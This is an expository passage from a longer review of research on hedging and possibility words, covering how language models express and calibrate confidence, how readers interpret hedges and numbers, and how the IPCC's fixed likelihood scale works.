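Both of these studies told the models to hedge. Without that instruction, models may rarely do so. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used phrases such as "it's possible" or "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses. In their own analysis of five commercial models, Ulmer and colleagues found that hedging depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. The strength of some models' statements tracked their accuracy perfectly, while other models made stronger statements when they were right less often.

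In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions twice, once plainly and once with a request to hedge if uncertain, to measure the effect of the request. To score how confident the answers sounded, they had people rate thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small program to predict the ratings.

The table gives results for SimpleQA. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right. The sorting score is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

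| Model | Gap, plain question | Gap, told to hedge | Sorting, plain question | Sorting, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | 20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61 | 33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48 | 34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70 | 43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5, although GPT-5 hedged better when it reasoned for longer before answering. These results may not apply to the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

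The human ratings also depend partly on the instructions, which included worked examples. One example gave a score of 30 to the sentence "It might have been on April 15 2011". Raters who followed it would have given similar sentences scores near 30, however they normally understand "might".

Tao and colleagues collected the sentences by asking four models to state the same answer at several levels of confidence. They print one full response, about how old Ken Noda was when he performed at the White House. "Was likely 20" appears under moderate confidence and "it's possible he was 20" under low confidence. The possibility words "could have been", "may have been" and "possibly" all appear under the lowest level, just above refusing to answer. This is a single response, but it fits the order people give these words in surveys.

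Training can also change how a model hedges. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 8,000 pairs of questions and hedged answers. On the NQ-Open questions, the gap after plain questions fell from 44 to 28 points and the sorting score rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the gap fell only from 78 to 76 points. A model's use of "possibly" can therefore change from one version to the next while readers understand the word as they did before.

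### Counting words in free text

Another approach is to let models write without any instruction about hedging and count the words they use. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared modal verbs in human and AI writing, including news-style narratives, answers to questions, short stories and student essays. They were studying obligation, so they counted "must", "should", "have to" and similar forms.

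People used these words more often than language models did in every comparison. In short stories written to the same prompts, the rate per 10,000 words was 25.7 for people, 7.6 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In student essays, it was 52.9 for people and 25.3 for GPT-4o.

The lists leave out "can", "could", "may" and "might", except in negative forms. "Can't" occurred 4.9 times per 10,000 words in human writing and 0.9 times in AI writing, averaged over the narratives and the answers to questions. "Cannot" was more common in AI writing, at 1.2 times compared with 0.7 in human writing. People used the two forms combined more than twice as often as AI did. Hart and colleagues attribute the difference to style, because models learn from a lot of formal, edited prose, in which contractions are rare. Words for impossibility, such as "impossible" and "not possible", were rare in both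 kinds of writing and showed no consistent difference.

The gap in "can't" may come from the apostrophe rather than the idea of possibility, so it is weak evidence that models also use "can" less than people do. The differences between models and people also vary with the kind of text. GPT-4o used "need to" far less than students did in essays, but ChatGPT used it more than people did in answers to questions.

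AI writing may contain fewer hedges overall than human writing, at least in academic book reviews. Hart and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao and Liu in which ChatGPT used significantly fewer hedges than human reviewers.

Even a complete count of "can" would be of little use for studying unlikely outcomes, because it would combine uses that express permission or ability with uses that mark a point in a range. Hart and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the words they counted, so they interpret their counts as showing which forms writers use, not what each form means.

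Sorting the sentences by meaning wouldn't be enough either. Suppose two reviewers each write "the battery can last" ten times. One always gives a time that five batteries in a hundred reach, and the other gives a time that half reach. The count for the phrase is the same for both reviewers. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what each reviewer knew about the batteries, and collections of ordinary text seldom include this.

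### Do models reserve possibility words for tail outcomes?

Language models do not use possibility words only for unlikely outcomes, at least when they hedge their own answers. When asked again, Qwen3 32B stood by most of the answers in which it had written "might", and in some subjects by nearly nine in ten.

It matters more to readers whether models also write "can" or "possible" for an outcome with a 5% chance without saying how rare it is. None of the studies described above tests this, because none shows a model a range of outcomes and records which one it calls possible. It is plausible that models do this, since people do and models learn from human text. GPT-5.4's orderly use of the seven terms suggests otherwise, but the model had no possibility word to choose.

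### An experiment that would answer the question

A which-outcome task for models would need little more than the materials psychologists already have. A researcher would give a model the number of batteries that lasted each time, and ask it to complete one sentence with the number of hours that fits best. The main versions would be:

- "The battery can last ... hours."
- "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours."
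- "It would not be surprising if the battery lasted ... hours."
- "There is a 5% chance that the battery will last ... hours."

On the original chart, a model that uses words as people do should choose 3.5 hours for "possible". A model that works from a table matching words to probabilities, with "possible" at 40 to 50%, should choose 2.5 hours, which about half the batteries reached. But a model that took "possible" to mean "rare" would also choose 3.5 hours.

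The falling and rising charts that Juanchich and colleagues used with students can separate these explanations. On the falling chart, 40% of batteries last 1.5 hours and 5% last 3.5, and the rising chart reverses this. The three explanations predict different pairs of answers for "possible":

| How the model chooses | Falling chart | Rising chart |
|---|---|---|
| Like most people, the highest value | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
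| From a word-to-number table | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| By taking "possible" to mean "rare" | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Neither chart is enough alone, because on each one, two of the explanations lead to the same prediction. The predictions for "can" are the same as for "possible" if the number for "can" is also near 40 or 50%, but the human results on the charts are for "possible" only.

The sentence with "5%" is a check. The right answer is 3.5 hours on the falling chart and 1.5 on the rising one, however the model interprets possibility words. If a model gets this wrong, it has probably misread the chart, and its other answers are weak evidence of how it interprets those words.

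Answers for "would not be surprising" are harder to predict, because these charts have no human results for it. The answer on the original chart could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 hours, depending on whether the phrase works like "expected" or like "entirely possible". The word-to-number account can't be used to predict the answer until somebody has asked people, or the model, what percentage the phrase suggests. The researcher should therefore run the same test on a group of people.

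#### Outcomes without a scale

In the category condition, the model would complete "It is possible that the car is ..." for a collection that is 65% black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white. Most people choose black. A table that assigns each word a number also leads to black if it puts "possible" above 42.5%, halfway between grey and black, and to grey if it puts the word lower. So this condition does little to separate these two accounts.

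The car question also helps test whether a model that answers 3.5 hours on both battery charts has a general habit of naming something striking. If the model then says that the car could be white, its habit differs from people's, because people tend to choose extreme values only when the outcomes lie on a scale.

#### Letting the model choose the words

The free-choice condition comes closest to what an assistant does. The model would see the chart and could describe the battery life in any sentence, including one with "can", which the human version did not allow.

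A model that writes like the people in those experiments would mostly write that the battery is "likely" to last about 2.5 hours, and would rarely mention the extremes. The important sentences are the ones that do mention 3.5 hours. There, a model with human-like usage would write "can last" or "up to", often without giving a frequency. A model that translates the 5% into words would write "very unlikely" or give the number.

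The request should also come from different people, such as a buyer with a long flight ahead, a shop that wants an advertisement and an engineer who wants a summary. A model might give the engineer the most common value and the shop the longest one. If so, a single average would hide the cases where readers are most likely to be misled.

#### Some practical precautions

Asking a model the same question a hundred times may add little information, since GPT-5.4 gave the same term in every repetition of Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' test. Tests would be more informative if they used many different products and ranges and counted each as one observation. New products would also help because the battery experiments were published in 2013, and a model's training data may describe them.

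Each sentence should come in a fresh conversation, so that an answer to "possible" can't influence the answer to "can". Half of the charts should list the times from longest to shortest, in case the model tends to choose the last line. The researcher should also ask each model, separately, what percentage it gives "can" and "possible", and use those numbers instead of the human averages for the word-to-number predictions.

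Finally, a researcher who has the same model before and after preference training could use the test to find out where a human-like pattern comes from. The earlier version may not follow instructions well, but it can continue a text, so the researcher could give it the chart followed by "The battery can last" and record the probability it assigns to each of the five times. If 3.5 hours already ranks highest, the model probably learned the pattern from human writing. If it ranks highest only after preference training, that training is the more likely source.

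## Experiments on how readers hear possibility words

A possibility word misleads when a reader takes it to mean a different chance than the writer intended. Psychologists have mostly studied this using people's forecasts of events, such as a rise in sea level or in a share price, while computer scientists have mostly used AI answers to factual questions, where a hedge expresses doubt about the answer. Few experiments of either kind include a possibility word, so applying their results to these words requires some care.

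### "Possible" rises in the sea level

The forecasting experiments most relevant to "possible" are about climate change. In *How much will the sea level rise?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2017), participants chose an outcome and then judged how likely it was. They saw a chart, attributed to the IPCC, that projected sea level rises of 10 to 18 inches by 2100. The most common value appeared in 40% of the projections, and the lowest and highest in 10% each.

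People completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches". They then moved a slider between 0 and 100% to show how likely they thought that rise was.

The first three experiments used Americans recruited online. They tested "unlikely" with 93 people, "possible" with 98 and "virtually certain" with 88. About a third of the people in each experiment saw the word, another third saw a range of percentages in its place, and the rest saw the mixed format, with the range in brackets after the word, as in "It is possible (probability between 33% and 66%)". In the fourth experiment, 89 psychology students in London completed a sentence at each of the three levels, all in the same format. These are the results for "possible":

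| | Word | Range | Word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online participants** | | | |
| Named an extreme value (%) | 47 | 18 | 3 |
| Average frequency of the named value (%) | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| Average judged chance (%) | 58 | 54 | 55 |
| **Students** | | | |
| Named an extreme value (%) | 64 | 36 | 32 |
| Average frequency of the named value (%) | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Average judged chance (%) | 49 | 47 | 53 |

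Juanchich and Sirota sum up the result with the example of people who call a rise of 18 inches possible and then believe it has a 50% chance, though it occurred in only 10% of the projections. This describes many participants, but not all. About half of the online group who saw "possible" alone named a value at one end of the chart, and the others named a more common one. On average, they overestimated the chance of the value they had named by 32 points.

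#### What the numbers changed

Printing the range, 33 to 66%, with the word improved people's choices. Only the most common value, at 40%, fell within that range, so only one bar on the chart fit. Almost nobody in the online group named an extreme value when given both the word and the range. The students' choices also improved, but a third of them still named an extreme value.

The range improved people's judgments of the chance much less. In the online group, the mixed format cut the average overestimate from 32 to 18 points, but almost all of this came from people naming values that were more common. The judged chance fell only from 58% to 55%. Among the students, the overestimate didn't shrink.

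People seem to have judged the chance from the sentence and paid little attention to the chart. "Possible" suggests about 50% to many people, and the middle of the printed range is also about 50%, so someone who answers from either will give roughly the same number whichever bar they picked.

Another explanation is that people were judging the chance of *at least* the rise they had named. This fits the "virtually certain" experiment well, where people put the chance at 67%. The values they named occurred in about 32% of the projections, and rises at least that large occurred in 74%. But it doesn't explain why someone would call 18 inches possible and put the chance at 50%. The chance of at least 18 inches is still only 10%, and if the person meant "up to 18 inches", it would be 100%.

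With "unlikely", the range cut the share of extreme values from 90% to 15%, but people who saw only "between 10% and 33%" then judged the chance of their chosen rise to be 54% on average, well above that range. Many of them may have switched to the "at least" reading, since rises at least as large as those they named occurred in 76% of the projections. Numbers don't prevent this misunderstanding unless the sentence also makes clear whether the amount is exact, a minimum or a maximum. Juanchich and Sirota recommend that forecasters state this.

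People's opinions about climate change had little influence on which value they chose. In the experiment on "possible", however, those who believed more firmly in climate change overestimated the chance by more, with a correlation of 0.39. A reader who already expects a large rise in sea level may therefore take "possible" to mean a higher chance than a sceptic does.

#### Speakers judging their own sentences

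Each participant in these experiments had chosen the number in the sentence and had seen on a chart how rare it was, so they weren't readers in the usual sense. Somebody who hears "It is possible that the sea will rise 18 inches" from another person has no chart to check it against. It seems reasonable to expect such a listener to judge the likelihood no better than the participants did, but the experiments didn't test this.

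Juanchich and Sirota also asked the students a slightly different question, about how likely their sentences made the outcome sound rather than how likely the students believed it was. A student could correctly report that "possible" suggests about 50% while remembering that the true figure was 10%. The online experiment is therefore the better evidence that using the word changes what people believe.

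### Judging a forecaster after the event

Readers also use forecasters' words to decide afterwards who was right. Teigen tested this in the 1980s with two invented forecasters. One said it was "possible" that oil would cost $20 by October, and the other said it was "not quite certain".

Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that a price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". He asked one group of people which forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Two thirds chose the one who said "not quite certain", which suggested a chance of perhaps 70%. He asked another group to imagine that the price did reach $20 and to say which forecaster had been more right. Two thirds of that group chose the one who said "possible".

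A scoring rule would give the opposite result. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If "possible" meant 40% and "not quite certain" meant 70%, the scores would be 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the second forecaster would have done much better.

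Teigen explains the result by directionality. "Possible" draws attention to the price reaching $20, and "not quite certain" draws attention to its falling short. Once the price has reached $20, the forecaster who said "possible" seems to have been on the right track.

This gives forecasters a reason to like possibility words. A forecaster who says that an event with a 5% chance "could" happen gets credit if it happens, and nobody can say that the statement was false if it doesn't. Teigen's example covers only an event that happened, so it doesn't show how much credit a forecaster loses when the event doesn't happen.

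Directionality also affects what people do before they know the outcome. Teigen describes an experiment from 1999 in which people were willing to try a treatment that had "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain".

#### When numbers protect a reputation

Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a "20% chance" keeps more credibility than one who called it "unlikely". People may simply trust numbers more, but the study tested only forecasts that turned out wrong. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) therefore added forecasts that turned out right.

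In Collins and Mandel's first experiment, 258 Americans and Canadians imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to increase substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast and that the stock had gone up or down. They rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in the future. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into one measure of credibility.

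When the stock rose, participants found the adviser who had said "20%" more credible than the one who had said "unlikely", as in the earlier studies. When the stock fell, they found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible. Both differences were large, at 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations. Credibility did not differ between advisers who had said "likely" and those who had said "70%".

A second experiment, with 601 people and forecasts of 25% and 75%, showed the same pattern. The differences were 0.80 standard deviations when the low forecast proved wrong and 0.46 when it proved right.

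So whether people prefer a number depends on what the words seem to advise. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so an adviser who says a rise is "unlikely" gets more credit if the stock falls, and more blame if it rises, than one who says there is "a 20% chance" of a rise. "A 20% chance" is less clear as advice because it mentions the chance of a rise without discouraging the buyer. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like encouragement, so they have the same effect.

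Consistent with this explanation, participants rated words as clearer for expressing a recommendation than a probability, and the reverse was true of numbers. Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should keep forecasts and advice separate, using numbers for the forecast and arguments for the advice.

Collins and Mandel also considered a simpler explanation. If people took "unlikely" to mean much less than 25%, it would be a bolder forecast than the number, so a forecaster who used it would get more credit when right and more blame when wrong. But when the researchers asked people what "unlikely" meant, the average answer was 48%, which seems to rule out this explanation. That figure is very odd, though, since the average in Kucharski's survey was 19%. Some participants may have misread the question, perhaps by giving the chance that the stock would *not* rise, so the explanation is harder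 to dismiss than Collins and Mandel suggest.

Neither experiment tested a possibility word. "Possible" is positive, like "a 20% chance", so people might judge an adviser who called a rise "possible" more like the one who gave the number than like the one who said "unlikely". This fits the oil-price result.

### Words and numbers in risky decisions

Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, used decisions about real money to test whether correcting the number readers attach to a word removes the misunderstanding. It should if the wrong number is the only cause.

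In one experiment, 200 people in Britain each received five lottery tickets, one at a time. A winning ticket paid 200 pence and a losing one paid nothing. Of the 200 people, 149 saw the chance of winning described by a phrase from the IPCC's scale, and the other 51 saw it as a percentage. Each person named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket, and a computer then made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer was above the named price, the person sold the ticket for the amount offered. Otherwise, they kept it. This method gives people a reason to be honest, because asking for more than the ticket is worth to them could make them miss a good offer, and asking for less could make them accept a bad one.

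At the end, people who had seen phrases said what percentage each one meant. The average prices, before any adjustment, were:

| Phrase | Percentage | Average winnings (pence) | Price with phrase (pence) | Price with number (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1 | 2 | 76 | 75 |
| Unlikely | 25 | 50 | 89 | 98 |
| About as likely as not | 50 | 100 | 109 | 120 |
| Likely | 75 | 150 | 140 | 154 |
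| Virtually certain | 99 | 198 | 163 | 173 |

People asked for a lower price when they had read a phrase than when they had seen the number, except at the lowest chance. The differences for the three highest chances were only weakly significant. Bodenberger and Thommes then limited the comparison to people who had translated a phrase roughly as intended, and matched them by age and gender with people who had seen the number. In this comparison, the phrase lowered the price by 14 pence at 50% and by 23 pence at 75%, both significant differences.

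So someone who correctly takes "likely" to mean about 75% may still value the ticket less than someone who reads "75%". Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets whose exact odds are unknown. The first reader may not be sure that "likely" means about 75%, even though that interpretation is correct.

This doesn't always make the decision worse. At 50%, people who saw the number asked for 20 pence more than the ticket would pay on average, and those who saw the phrase asked for an amount closer to that average. The phrase clearly led to a less accurate price only at 75%.

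For unlikely outcomes, the experiment found no reliable difference between words and numbers, but the prices were a poor measure of what people understood. People wanted about 75 pence for a ticket worth 2 pence on average, whether they had read "1%" or "exceptionally unlikely", perhaps because they enjoyed the gamble or misunderstood how the sale worked. None of the five phrases was a possibility word, so the experiment doesn't show how people would price a ticket that "could win".

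### How sure an AI sounds

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write correct answers to multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi, phrasing each answer in many ways, from very confident to very doubtful. They then chose 80 answers in each language and recruited ten native speakers per language to read them.

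These readers didn't judge whether an answer was right. They judged how likely the AI *seemed to think* it was right, and gave the lowest and highest chance that fitted the wording. After Terranova and colleagues had removed people who failed their checks, seven readers remained for Hindi, eight for Chinese, nine for Japanese and ten for each of the other languages. These are the average limits across all 80 answers:

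| Language | Lowest chance (%) | Highest chance (%) | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 61 | 23 |
| German | 37 | 61 | 24 |
| French | 37 | 63 | 25 |
| Italian | 47 | 69 | 22 |
| Japanese | 34 | 60 | 26 |
| Chinese | 41 | 66 | 24 |
| Hindi | 39 | 68 | 29 |

On average, then, a reader accepted a range of more than 20 percentage points for one hedged sentence. This supports the suspicion raised by the surveys that people who give a single percentage for a phrase are making a rough choice among several they would accept.

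Speakers of different languages differed most in how they heard the least confident answers. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in these than speakers of the other languages did. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the most confident answers. For moderately confident answers, only two of the 21 pairs of languages differed significantly.

Terranova and colleagues take this as evidence of cultural and linguistic differences between readers, but the sentences also differed, because GPT-5 mini wrote them separately for each language. If the model wrote firmer sentences in Italian when asked for low confidence, Italian readers would be right to hear more confidence in them. With only seven to ten readers per language, a few unusual readers could also shift an average noticeably.

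#### Where readers split

The readers' ranges usually overlapped to form one continuous block. For about 11% of the answers, they formed separate groups, often because one person disagreed with everyone else. In English, at least two people fell outside the majority's group on only three answers: "There's a chance this is correct", "I guess d" and "I barely have any confidence in this".

Japanese had eight such answers, including one that means roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some readers took the double hedge to mean almost no confidence, and others low to moderate confidence. The sample is only a handful of sentences, but the disagreement resembles the one Mosteller and Youtz found over "possible" among people reading single words.

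Terranova and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the ranges for each answer. Its curve shows how strongly the readers as a group supported each percentage. For a range from l to u, the share of the curve's area between the two limits is F(u) − F(l), where F(x) is the area to the left of x. They chose the curve that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of these shares, which favors curves with much of their area where many ranges overlap.

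A beta distribution describes a wide range of opinion better than one number does, but it can have two peaks only if they are at 0 and 100%. If half the readers took "there's a chance" to mean about 5% and half took it to mean about 50%, a beta distribution could not have a peak for each group.

The checks on readers could also hide part of the disagreement. Terranova and colleagues excluded people who gave a maximum above 60% to answers with low certainty, but someone who takes "possible" literally, as anything above zero, might well do this. They didn't exclude anyone in English, so the check can't have affected the English results.

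#### Comparing the words with the models' accuracy

Terranova and colleagues also tested whether 23 open-weight models hedge when they are likely to be wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities a model computed for the answer letters best predicted whether it was right. The next best predictor was how often it gave each answer when asked the question ten times, followed by its hedges. The percentages it stated were the worst predictor. The models were better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French, where the difference wasn't significant.

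When medium-sized models answered without a list of options, however, their hedges had a lower calibration error (0.49) than their internal probabilities (0.54). Both figures are very poor. An error of 0.49 means confidence and accuracy differed by about 49 percentage points on average. The test didn't include the larger commercial assistants, so these figures may not apply to them.

### What people believe after reading a hedge

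In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely an AI's answer was to be right, because people can notice that an AI sounds unsure and still believe its answer.

The 301 participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Each read 40 questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants' estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they computed from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

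In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. People's estimates matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' internal confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. For the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated how often the answers were right.

People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, and they seldom could tell when a model's internal confidence was low. In comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one, GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only 59% of the time. The results for the other two models were similar.

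In the second experiment, each explanation now began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in a long, short or very short version. People believed the "sure" answers most, the "somewhat sure" answers less and the "not sure" answers least. They also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them recognise wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the models' internal confidence. They chose two confidence limits and kept only the responses whose phrase matched the confidence level: "not sure" below the lower limit, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the upper one. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

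This analysis used a selection of existing data, so no participant spent a whole session with an assistant whose hedges were reliable. People might learn to rely on such hedges more or stop noticing them. The better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. People mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

Hedges can help readers only as far as a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed how well it does so on realistic factual questions. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer typically had the higher confidence 70 to 85% of the time, which is close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with their older models. Cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would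 mean discarding more than half of its right answers. Even readers who understood every hedge perfectly would therefore distrust many right answers.

### What people do after reading a hedge

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured decisions as well as beliefs. They asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", and everyone could also search the internet.

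One group saw AI answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" on half of the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers. Half of the answers were right, and Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
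|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer (%) | 81 | 75 | 78 | 58 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Answered correctly (%) | 64 | 73 | 68 | 74 |

The people in the last group didn't see the AI's answers, so their 58% shows how often people would reach the same answer on their own.

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement, confidence and the wish to use the system, and raised the share of correct answers. Impersonal hedges mostly shifted these results the same way, but the differences from the group without hedges weren't significant.

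In Kim and colleagues' study, people in the group that saw impersonal hedges agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the unhedged ones, which suggests that these hedges had some effect. In the group that saw first-person hedges, the figures were 73% and 80%, and the difference wasn't significant. People in the impersonal group may have trusted the unhedged answers more because they had no hedge. One participant in the first-person group wrote that they assumed the AI was usually correct when it sounded confident.

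The gain in correct answers also depends on this AI's low accuracy. It was right half the time, while people without it got 74% right, so anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, randomly placed hedges could make people's answers worse, and hedges would help only if they appeared mainly on the wrong answers.

#### "Maybe" beside "I'm not sure"

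Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested a possibility word on its own. One low-confidence explanation in Steyvers and colleagues' study says that two carts "may have different velocities", but it begins with "I am not sure", so its effect on readers can't be attributed to "may" alone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) comes closer, because it gives the share of people who relied on an AI's answer for each of many phrases:

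| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0 |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4 |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8 |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52 |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68 |
| I would answer it's | 68 |
| It's most likely it's | 84 |
| I am certain it's | 96 |

Almost nobody relied on the answers that contained the possibility word "maybe". But "maybe" always appeared with a statement of doubt, which could have had the same effect alone. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so small differences, such as 0 versus 8%, mean little.

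These figures are far below the 40% that people typically give "might happen" in surveys, but the two results are compatible. Someone who thinks an answer has a 40% chance of being right has good reason not to rely on it, and if everyone thought so, almost no one might rely on it. The rate of reliance therefore isn't an estimate of the probability readers have in mind.

### When an assistant says "this could happen"

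None of these experiments tests how people read an assistant's statement that an event could happen. In the forecasting studies, the forecasts come from other people or the participants themselves. In the studies of AI text, the AI hedges its answers to factual questions, not predictions of events.

People gave "could happen" a median of 40% in Kucharski's survey, and AI hedges affect what readers believe. So if an assistant writes that a laptop battery "could fail during the flight" when the chance is 5%, many readers may imagine something like 40%. This is an inference from people who read the phrase without a speaker, so it could be wrong. The number readers imagine may be higher if they think an assistant has worked out the chance and wouldn't mention a remote one, or lower if they have seen so many cautious warnings from assistants that they ignore "could" altogether.

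The difference would affect decisions. Suppose a spare battery costs £30 and a failure would cost the traveller £200. The spare is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 15%. At 5%, the expected loss is £10, so the traveller should not buy the spare. A traveller who takes the chance to be 40% expects to lose £80 and buys it.

To test this, a researcher could show people the sentence about the battery and ask how many of 100 such batteries would fail during the flight, and whether they would buy the spare. The researcher would tell some people that the sentence came from an AI assistant and others that it came from a technician. Further groups would read "There is a 5% chance that the battery will fail during the flight" or the word and the number together. Comparing the assistant and technician groups would show whether the human surveys apply to AI text, and the decision about the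 spare would show whether the misunderstanding affects what readers do.

The sentence "The battery can last 3.5 hours" needs a separate test, because readers may take the number as a limit. The researcher would have to ask readers how many of 100 batteries last *at least* 3.5 hours.

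## What the IPCC's fixed scale shows

A fixed lexicon is a published list that ties each allowed probability word to a numerical range, so that readers have less to guess about what writers mean. The best-studied one belongs to the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Psychologists have tested its terms on readers in two dozen countries, and those tests are the closest thing to a trial of whether such a list works.

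### Likelihood and confidence

The current list comes from a guidance note that the IPCC gave its authors in 2010. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, set out its seven main terms:

| Term | Chance (%) |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1 or less |
| Very unlikely | 10 or less |
| Unlikely | 33 or less |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 |
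| Likely | 66 or more |
| Very likely | 90 or more |
| Virtually certain | 99 or more |

Authors can also use "more likely than not" for any chance above 50%, "extremely unlikely" for 5% or less, and "extremely likely" for 95% or more.

The IPCC uses a separate scale to rate how well supported a finding is. It has five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and none stands for a percentage. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) explains that confidence should rise with the quality and consistency of the evidence and with the agreement among scientists.

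An IPCC report used both scales in one sentence when it called the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents this century "very unlikely", with "high confidence". The first phrase gives the collapse a chance of at most 10%, and the second means that the authors trust the evidence for that estimate. A hurried reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean that the collapse is probable.

### Ranges inside other ranges

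"Likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, so it includes all of "very likely" and "virtually certain". The low end of the scale overlaps in the same way, so an outcome with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This lets authors use the wider term when they can't defend the narrower one.

The table in the 2007 report defined "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%, so "likely" could be read as either 66 to 100% or 66 to 90%. Readers who see both terms in the same report have good reason to infer the narrower range, because they will suppose that an author who wrote "likely" had a reason not to write "very likely". This is the same implicature that leads listeners to take "possible" to mean "not certain".

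The misunderstanding may make little difference on average. If every chance within a range is equally plausible, "likely" averages 83% on the official definition and 78% on the narrower reading, and "unlikely" averages 16.5% and 21.5%, respectively. These five-point differences are small compared with the disagreement among readers. The misunderstanding matters more for tail outcomes, because a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 10 to 33% has ruled out a 5% chance, which the writer may have meant.

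### "Cannot be ruled out"

The IPCC's scale leaves out "possible", "can", "could" and "might". These words are literally true of any chance above zero, so their range would cover nearly the whole scale and would be of little use to readers. The IPCC still has to mention severe outcomes whose chance it can't estimate, and it uses its own possibility word for them.

The physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report (2021) projects a likely sea level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions are very high. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, and marks this as "low confidence". Deep uncertainty means that experts don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them. The summary also uses "cannot be ruled out" for the collapse of an ice sheet and abrupt changes in ocean circulation.

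"Cannot be ruled out" means only that the chance is above zero. The "likely" range of 0.6 to 1 metre doesn't give readers an upper limit on that chance, because it covers only processes in which the IPCC has at least medium confidence, and the 2-metre figure depends on others. Readers therefore can't subtract the range's minimum probability of 66% from 100% and conclude that everything outside the range has at most a 34% chance.

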